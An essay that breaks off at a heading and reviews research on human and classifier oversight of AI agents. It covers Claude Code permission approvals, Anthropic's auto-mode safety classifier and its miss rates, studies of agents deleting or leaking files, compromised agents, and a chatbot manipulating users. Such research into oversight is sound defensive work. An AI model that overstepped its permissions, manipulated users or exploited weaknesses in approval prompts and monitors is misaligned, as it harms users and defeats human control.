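Programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts, a higher rate than real users have.

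Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those plans. They are clearly willing to reject what the agent proposes, though probably not for safety reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding is easier to spot in a plan than in a permission prompt, which usually shows a single command.

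Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would stop a dangerous action. The testers did coding work in a test environment, not on their own code or real projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

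Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The share who refused fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

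Anthropic also put the same commands through a classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action is dangerous. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its success rate didn't fall as sessions went on. In Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default for many users in August 2026, the classifier replaces most approval prompts with a machine-enforced check:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
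2. The classifier makes a quick first judgment on everything else and flags whatever looks doubtful. In Anthropic's early tests on 10,000 real actions, this step flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones.
3. The classifier then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions and releases most of them, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%.
4. If it still blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and turns to the user.

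The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It still produces more false alarms than real ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of those, only about one block in six would be justified. But after a false alarm, the agent usually just has to try again and the user doesn't have to do anything, so people don't learn to ignore later alarms.

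### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

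People caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, people should have caught about 16 (13.6%). A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the testers' decisions were independent of one another. Some commands were probably hard for both to identify as dangerous. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

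A developer might add more than this on their own project. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. (With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.) In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant. The paid testers had no project of their own to protect and, like the role-players in the 2007 bank experiment, had nothing to lose.

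Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was explaining why it had made the classifier the default. Its evidence from real use is consistent with the result but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Figures for flagged sessions also don't show how common harm is overall. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

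### People refused more when the request was in plain language

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport, and 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's private messages.

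One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and prompted people about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved overreaching actions when a prompt appeared.

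| Overreaching action | Asked about everything | AI model filtered the prompts | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven overreaching actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

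People who judged every action refused 60% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. They also allowed 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing at random.

Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words and included the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command.
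- Supervising the assistant was the only task. Anthropic's testers were also trying to get coding work done.
- Seven of the 18 actions overreached, so people were looking for something common. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session, and rare targets are easier to miss.
- The day contained at most 18 prompts, too few for much habituation.
- Beforehand, Yan had asked everyone whether an assistant should do things such as buying unrequested extras or reading private messages on its own. These questions covered six of the seven overreaching actions. The seventh, the call to the airport, was the one people approved most often.

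The experiments changed all of these at once, so they can't show which mattered most. They also measured different mistakes. Nobody wants a destructive command to run, but some people may have welcomed the insurance, and a phone call to the airport is harmless. If the call is excluded, people who judged every action approved 32% of the overreaching ones.

Filtering out harmless prompts didn't make people more suspicious of the rest. Seven in ten of the second group's prompts concerned overreach, yet that group approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than the first group did.

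The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision until later. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. That figure somewhat understates how well the rules worked, because the people most opposed to a kind of action could choose "never" and would see no prompt about it. But even counting the actions that rules blocked automatically, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who judged each one. Some people had said beforehand that the assistant should never do a particular thing, but when they later saw a prompt about it, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Yan's experiment can't show why, and people felt about equally in control in all three groups.

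### Commands that few people can read

The approval prompts programmers see are often much harder to judge than Yan's. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, for example by deleting, overwriting or leaking them. They judged that user approval had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough to decide (a few involved both problems). People report failures more than successes, so these numbers don't show how often approval goes wrong.

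In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. It also included an option to allow that editing command in future without approval. To check the request, the user had to find the part of the code that made the replacement and work out whether it would change anything else.

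Short commands can be just as obscure. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the file setup.py contains, and the prompt doesn't show the contents. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (~). In many command-line programs, a bare tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that instead. To catch this mistake, someone would have had to notice that the command lacked the punctuation that makes a tilde an ordinary character.

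Even a prompt that anyone can read may hide the danger, because the harm can depend on earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only.
2. Partway through, the agent goes wrong and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
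3. The agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knew what had gone into the file could tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested requests of this kind and others whose danger was visible in the request itself. Twenty volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and 110 of 120 safe ones. Half of the requests were unsafe and reviewing them was the only task, so people would probably catch a smaller share of the unsafe ones in ordinary work. Another 20 volunteers saw a redesigned prompt that stated the consequences and approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

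People took a median of 16 seconds to answer the conventional prompt. At that pace, a developer who got 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes answering them. Based on these figures, the developer would still approve more than half of the unsafe ones.

### Developers approve without looking closely

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Almost half (48%) said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called checking every request "exhausting". Another pointed out that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

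Three-quarters of these developers said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Checking selectively is sensible if they can recognise the dangerous requests, but a quick glance won't show them what setup.py contains or which rows went into report.csv.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, and 67% among everyone else. Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without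 leaving any trace in the code.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the danger probably didn't make anyone careless, but the result gives little reason to expect that publicising incidents would make people check more.

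Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to either answer repeated prompts or hand the decisions to an AI reviewer they might have little or no control over.

### Alerts helped, but most people still missed the problem

An agent can also warn users only when something looks suspicious, as a browser does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people, who each used AI agents for three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. Without telling them, the researchers had compromised every agent to work against its user. The researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

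| Warning | Where it appeared | People who noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every response from the agent | 20% |
| Interrupting alert | When the output was suspicious, until the person acknowledged it | 25% |

Far fewer people could say what was wrong. Of the people given the static notice, 2.7% correctly described the problem. The figure for the interrupting alert seems to have been about 17%.

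The ordering fits what happened with browser warnings, but the experiment can't establish that interrupting people worked better than reminding them. The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. With either set, the gap between 20% and 25% could easily be chance. The paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower percentages may be rates per task instead of per person. Because every task contained an attack, the experiment didn't measure how many people would have reported something unusual after seeing an alert when the agent was behaving normally.

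Even so, Li's alert appeared when there was a real problem and people had to respond to it, which is true of few real alerts. Three-quarters still reported nothing unusual. One likely reason is that they only had to acknowledge the alert. Someone who did so without understanding it went back to work with the compromised agent, whereas Chrome's redesigned certificate warning made the careless response the safe one.

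The alert also helped more when the output was easy to check. In a cover letter task, 40% of people with the alert noticed something, compared with 6% of those with the static notice. In a trip-planning task, where checking meant going through an itinerary's details, the figures were 15% and 8%. If the smaller group sizes are right, only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, which would make these differences imprecise.

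Among people who missed the problem, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often said afterwards that they trusted AI agents more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They apparently took the warning as proof that the system was protecting them, so it reassured them instead of alarming them.

People who had rated themselves good at spotting problems with AI were no more likely to notice harmful actions than those who hadn't. Technical experts were slightly less likely to notice them than other people with all three kinds of warning, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

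### Confident approval of faulty work

Sometimes there is no alert, and the person has to decide whether the agent's finished work is good enough. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the check didn't catch. The researchers had told all the programmers that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

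People readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5.

Hardly any of these misses happened because people did nothing. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The table shows how far people got with the 71 silent defects.

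| What people did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading through the code. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people checked without working out what might be wrong. Many reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code, which gave them little new evidence but may have made them feel that they had been careful. In another five cases, people had the evidence but didn't see what it meant.

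The time people spent on a task was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of that difference must be the time the repair took. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

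A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. If the effect is real, a single success was enough to make people less careful again, which would be a problem for anyone overseeing an agent that is usually right.

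But the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Over the whole experiment, people did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and a larger study could easily overturn it.

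## Which designs get a check done?

A design works if the people using it catch more of the dangers without refusing many more harmless cases. Both need to be measured, because an irritating enough prompt could make people refuse everything. Users' opinions are a poor substitute for these measurements, since several of the designs below were popular or made people feel more careful but helped them catch few extra mistakes.

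### Making people handle the important words

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested "attractors", changes to a dialog box that draw the eye to the important words. Some only changed the colours. Others left the safe button working but disabled the risky one until the person had waited, moved the mouse across the key words (the "swipe" design) or retyped them.

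In one experiment, more than 2,000 people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that seemed to need a Microsoft program. A box asked whether to install it and named the publisher, which was either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". In another, people repeatedly clicked "Yes" in the same box for up to two and a half minutes. Then a line of text in the box changed to an instruction to click "No" to finish early. The table compares four of the designs.

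| Design | Installed the genuine program | Installed the fake | Noticed the changed text at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| High-contrast text | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Swipe across the words | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the words | 60% | 32% | 74% |

The misspelt name made almost no difference with the ordinary box. Retyping halved installations of the fake program and barely affected installations of the genuine one. High-contrast text also worked well the first time people saw it, but after many repetitions it was no better than the ordinary box. The swipe result in the first experiment is less certain because it could be due to chance.

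Making people read the fake publisher's name didn't always stop them from installing the program. Of the 31 people who retyped the name and installed the program anyway, 23 could pick out the misspelt name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the error often said their antivirus software would protect them.

Making people wait seems to do little, on its own, to improve their judgment. In a third experiment, a game requested access to either one harmless file or everything on the computer. Lengthening the delay from five seconds to ten cut approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, and of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. The longer wait seems to have put people off both requests, though the groups had only about 35 people each.

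The follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied how often people saw the box before the text changed. Without an attractor, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third of its earlier level. There was no such fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by clicking carelessly. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) therefore gave 1,236 online participants a small bonus that grew as they worked, but that they lost entirely if they ignored an important instruction. (Everyone was paid the full amount in the end.) People became more careful, especially when each click earned more, but they still habituated, and the swipe design still helped. Losing the bonus once made people slightly more careful afterwards, perhaps only briefly.

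All the repetition experiments made answering boxes the main task, so people would probably catch less with these designs in ordinary work. The designs also take time. Users took a median of 37 seconds on their first swipe, and even practised users lost three or four seconds on each box. At that rate, swiping would add about six minutes to a day with 100 approval prompts, and retyping would add more.

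### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing interrupts someone who is about to accept an AI system's advice and makes them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than when the system only showed an explanation with its advice. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company choosing by user satisfaction would have picked a less effective design.

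Later results have been mixed. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) mention a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. They then tested the idea on chatbot conversations. In their experiment, 150 people were asked to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them in ten of 28 replies, for instance by flattering them or praising a worse hotel. For some participants, a cartoon watchdog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation.

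| Help that participants got | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Lesson on manipulation beforehand | 60% |
| Lesson plus a writing exercise | 59% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 54% |
| Warning they had to answer in writing | 63% |

Only the dismissible warning was significantly better than no help. Half the people without help chose the hotel that cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance (each group had 30 people). The experiment therefore doesn't show that requiring an answer does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either.

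One possible reason is that any reply unlocked the conversation, so people could just write "ok" in the empty text box. Retyping "Miicr0s0ft" requires them to deal with the evidence of fraud itself.

The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and neither warning increased flagging. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they can't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

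About a third of the dismissible warnings appeared on replies that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. If a chatbot manipulated people less often, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

### Making the check cheaper

If people skip checks because they take effort, reducing that effort should help more than adding an obstacle. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less work than solving the problem alone. Quoting the relevant sentence beside the claim might meet that condition where a link to a long paper may not, since reviewers say that finding the exact statement is one of the main obstacles to checking citations.

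There is still little evidence for placing sources beside claims. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the AI's answer. They chose this order after five students tried an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence, and some fixed on the answer first or trusted the tidy tables too readily. Six people with food-science experience then used the new system, and some traced errors back to the evidence. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether people caught more errors than with the ordinary window. They also point out that people can't notice a missing fact if it isn't in the evidence and they don't already know it.

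The evidence on approval prompts is better. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a redesigned prompt more than halved approvals of unsafe requests. They also tested two intermediate designs, each on another 20 people.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
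| The action's exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the same paper's invoice example, the last design quotes the instruction to send only summary totals. It also shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't indicate whether sending it would break the instruction, so the user still has to judge.

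Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the plausible effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the consequence was stated.

The better prompts also take about twice as long to answer as the plain one. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of a developer's day, and people would presumably start skimming long before then. The design therefore suits a few important decisions better than frequent small ones.

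Software has to work out an action's consequence before a prompt can state it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, and it detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. Software that has enough information to write a good warning often has enough to block the action without asking anyone. When they let the monitor do this with one agent, the number of attacked runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100.

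### Better records of what an agent did

People who review an agent's work after it finishes usually get a trace, a record of the agent's steps with explanations and sometimes screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the trace for a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

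In the first study, people used the existing trace and found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

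The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But many people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the approach but not mistakes in carrying it out.

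For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Every participant judged eight finished tasks, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
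| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts in the second row follow from the researchers' reported averages.) People missed the same number of errors as before. Accuracy rose slightly because they wrongly rejected two fewer right answers, which could easily be chance. They found errors faster, which is a benefit if it holds up in a larger study, but they were also more confident when they missed one.

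Green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Hossain's prompts didn't have this problem because their facts came from a separate recorder that did not use the agent's account.

### Practice and planted tests

At many airports, software inserts fake images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage. The software then notifies screeners that they caught or missed a test image. Planted tests like these could help with two problems.

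Planted dangers raise the base rate of prompts that look dangerous. Suppose a person answers 10,000 approval prompts a year and ten of them are dangerous. Adding 100 planted dangers raises that rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 92. People should then expect danger more often and so miss less of it.

Planting dangers also makes it possible to measure a reviewer's detection rate, because the total is known. Nobody can calculate this rate for real dangers, since the missed ones usually go unrecorded. A reviewer who catches 70 of 100 planted dangers has a detection rate of roughly 60% to 80% for dangers of that kind. Anthropic used this method when it showed each of its testers one dangerous command.

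One in 92 may still be too rare, since people in Wolfe's picture searches missed 30% of targets that appeared about that often. Reaching one in ten would take about 1,100 planted prompts. Letting software settle most of the harmless prompts would achieve the same rate with less work. Becker's experiments with added targets also suggest that practice on planted cases helps little with kinds of danger those cases rarely include. People also need to be told when they miss a dangerous request. Otherwise they learn that approving one has no consequences, as students may have in the app-store experiment.

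Companies already plant fake phishing emails among their employees' real ones, usually with a short lesson for anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the researchers ran ten fake phishing campaigns and randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

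Most people who clicked spent less than a minute on the training page, so many of them barely saw the lesson. They also received only ten fake emails in eight months, too small a share of their inbox to make phishing seem common, whereas an airport screener can see several fake threats in a shift. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the usual form of phishing training than against planted tests in general.

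Click rates depended far more on the email than on the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. An organisation could make its staff look careful or careless by choosing the email, so planted tests can track progress only if their difficulty stays the same.

### Alerts at the right moment

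An alert can reach people when they need it, so they don't have to remember a lesson. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension in which a second AI model reviews each chatbot reply for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence or flattery. A small coloured label under the reply shows whether the second model found any, and clicking the label shows the reasons. For one week, the extension recorded the conversations of 45 frequent chatbot users without showing the labels, then it showed the labels for the next week.

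Of the 45 users, 43 found it useful and 44 said it had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour hardly changed. In the first week, they questioned 8.7% of the replies that the hidden reviewer had flagged, by asking for sources, checking a fact or challenging the chatbot in their next message. In the second week, with the labels visible, they questioned 10.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

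They did challenge or correct the chatbot more often (6.2% of flagged replies, up from 2.4%), but they asked for sources less. These figures leave out checks made elsewhere, but in surveys people reported checking important information elsewhere slightly less often while the labels were on, and looking for other viewpoints significantly less. The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes may have other causes.

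Some people may have left the checking to the extension. One said it made them "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". But the lack of a flag is weak reassurance, because in a test on 100 conversations the reviewing model's judgments about whether there was a problem matched the researchers' only 75% of the time. A warning on some items can raise trust in the rest, as with partly labelled pictures.

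In the second week, 44% of replies had labels indicating a problem, which is often enough that people could quickly get used to such warnings. Participants earned up to $40 for rating the labels, so they had a reason to read them that ordinary users wouldn't. Nobody knows how much attention they would have paid to the labels after a month. In a week-long study of 104 people who watch short videos, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) found that a pop-up meant to curb endless scrolling worked at first but quickly lost its effect.

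The watchdog's dismissible warning got better results than these labels, possibly because it came with a bark and a question about the reply the user had just read, while the labels' reasons appeared only when people clicked. But users saw the watchdog for less than an hour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded a security message much less often when it was delayed until a natural break in their work. An agent could hold its less urgent questions until the user finishes typing.

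### One approval screen, before and after

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Delete the draft exports, but keep anything the client has signed." While tidying up, the agent moves six signed contracts into the folder of exports. It then asks for approval to run this command:

`rm -rf ./exports`

The prompt shows the command above the buttons "Allow", "Always allow" and "Deny". The command deletes the folder and everything in it without asking again. A programmer would recognise the command, but nobody could tell from this prompt that the folder now contains contracts.

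A redesigned screen might contain the following:

- The user's instruction, word for word.
- One sentence on the consequence: "This will delete 214 files, including six signed contracts that the agent moved here today."
- The names of the six contracts, each of which opens with a click.
- A bright blue button marked "Keep the files".
- A plain "Delete" link, which works only after the user has swiped across the words "six signed contracts".
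- A note that deleted files can be restored for 30 days.

| Change | Finding that supports it | How strong the support is |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the instruction and give exact details | With these and a log of earlier steps, people approved 33% of unsafe requests instead of 55% (Hossain and colleagues) | Fairly strong, though half the requests were unsafe |
| State the consequence | Approvals fell further, to 24%, in the same experiment | Weak, since the extra fall could be chance |
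| List the contracts on the screen | Explanations help when checking is easier than doing the task (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Indirect |
| Make the user swipe across the key words | After many repeats, 58% noticed a change instead of 14% (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | Strong for noticing, but not tested on agents |
| Make keeping the files the prominent choice | Chrome's opinionated design greatly raised adherence | Strong for browsers |
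| Allow the user to undo the deletion | People who could take back an answer missed 10% of rare targets instead of 31% (Fleck and Mitroff) | Suggestive, from small groups |

The swipe should appear only when there is a conflict like this one. If every deletion required a swipe, each would take several seconds longer, and the words underneath would usually be unimportant. The design no longer includes "Always allow" because that option would let the agent run later deletions without showing the user what they contained.

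The screen depends on software identifying the six files as signed contracts. If that identification is certain, the software should exclude them from the deletion without prompting the user. The user's judgment is useful when the identification is uncertain, for example because a contract has one signature and the client may have since withdrawn from it. If every deleted file can be restored for 30 days, most deletions don't need an approval prompt.

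## Which lessons from browser security carry over to AI oversight?

The lessons of browser security carry over best to AI checks that resemble checking whether a certificate has expired, which a browser can determine for certain. They carry over less well to checks such as whether a client still stands by a contract, because no program can tell that from a folder of files and somebody has to ask. Most checks on AI systems lie between these two cases.

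| Lesson | Citations | Confidence ratings | Agent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let software decide where it can | Only whether the source exists and contains the quotation | Only whether ratings are right on average | Largely, once the user's wishes are clear |
| Interrupt rarely | Holds | Holds, but low ratings make a poor trigger | Holds |
| Don't rely on reassuring signs | Holds | Holds | Holds |
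| Make the safe course the default | Hardly applies | Applies, at the cost of some right answers | Holds when stopping does no harm |

### What software can settle

Agent approvals have the most to gain from automation because software can often establish what an action will do. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that treats files cautiously. When an agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of all its inputs, even if no text was copied from them. The monitor then classifies each action as allowed, forbidden or unknown, so the software can block actions it can't trace instead of assuming they are safe.

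Finding out what the user wants is harder. A bank can have browsers require HTTPS for everybody, because no customer wants an unencrypted login page. *How Agents Ask for Permission* gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service and wouldn't satisfy someone who never wants to share passport details.

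Users could set their own rules, and the same paper examined 21 proposed systems that would let them. Twelve kept the effort low, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language. Of those twelve, five enforced the rules with the same result every time and two defined them formally, but none did both.

For citations, software can check that a source exists and that a quoted sentence appears in it. Deciding whether the sentence supports the claim takes judgment, and a source can support a claim that is false. For confidence ratings, software can check only whether they are accurate on average. If a developer takes 1,000 answers that a system rated 85% likely to be right and compares them with known correct answers, about 850 should match. A system can pass this test without showing which 150 answers are wrong.

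### Interrupting rarely takes a good trigger

Chrome could start asking users before making insecure connections only because such connections had become uncommon. A coding agent runs commands too often to ask the user about each one, so something has to choose which ones to ask about.

Yan got disappointing results from using the software's own confidence to decide when to ask the user. In a test separate from the experiment on people, an AI model sorted an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, so that software could apply the user's rules. If a user had forbidden a whole category, the model would have let through 14% of the tools in it. Referring every low-confidence case to the user cut this to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult, but the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

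*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more promising trigger for involving a person. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people and software together made more accurate decisions when the person had to choose from such a set. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits sorting X-rays better than judging a command or an essay.

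Citations rarely justify an interruption at all, except when software finds that a link is dead or that a quotation isn't in its source.

### Who draws the padlock?

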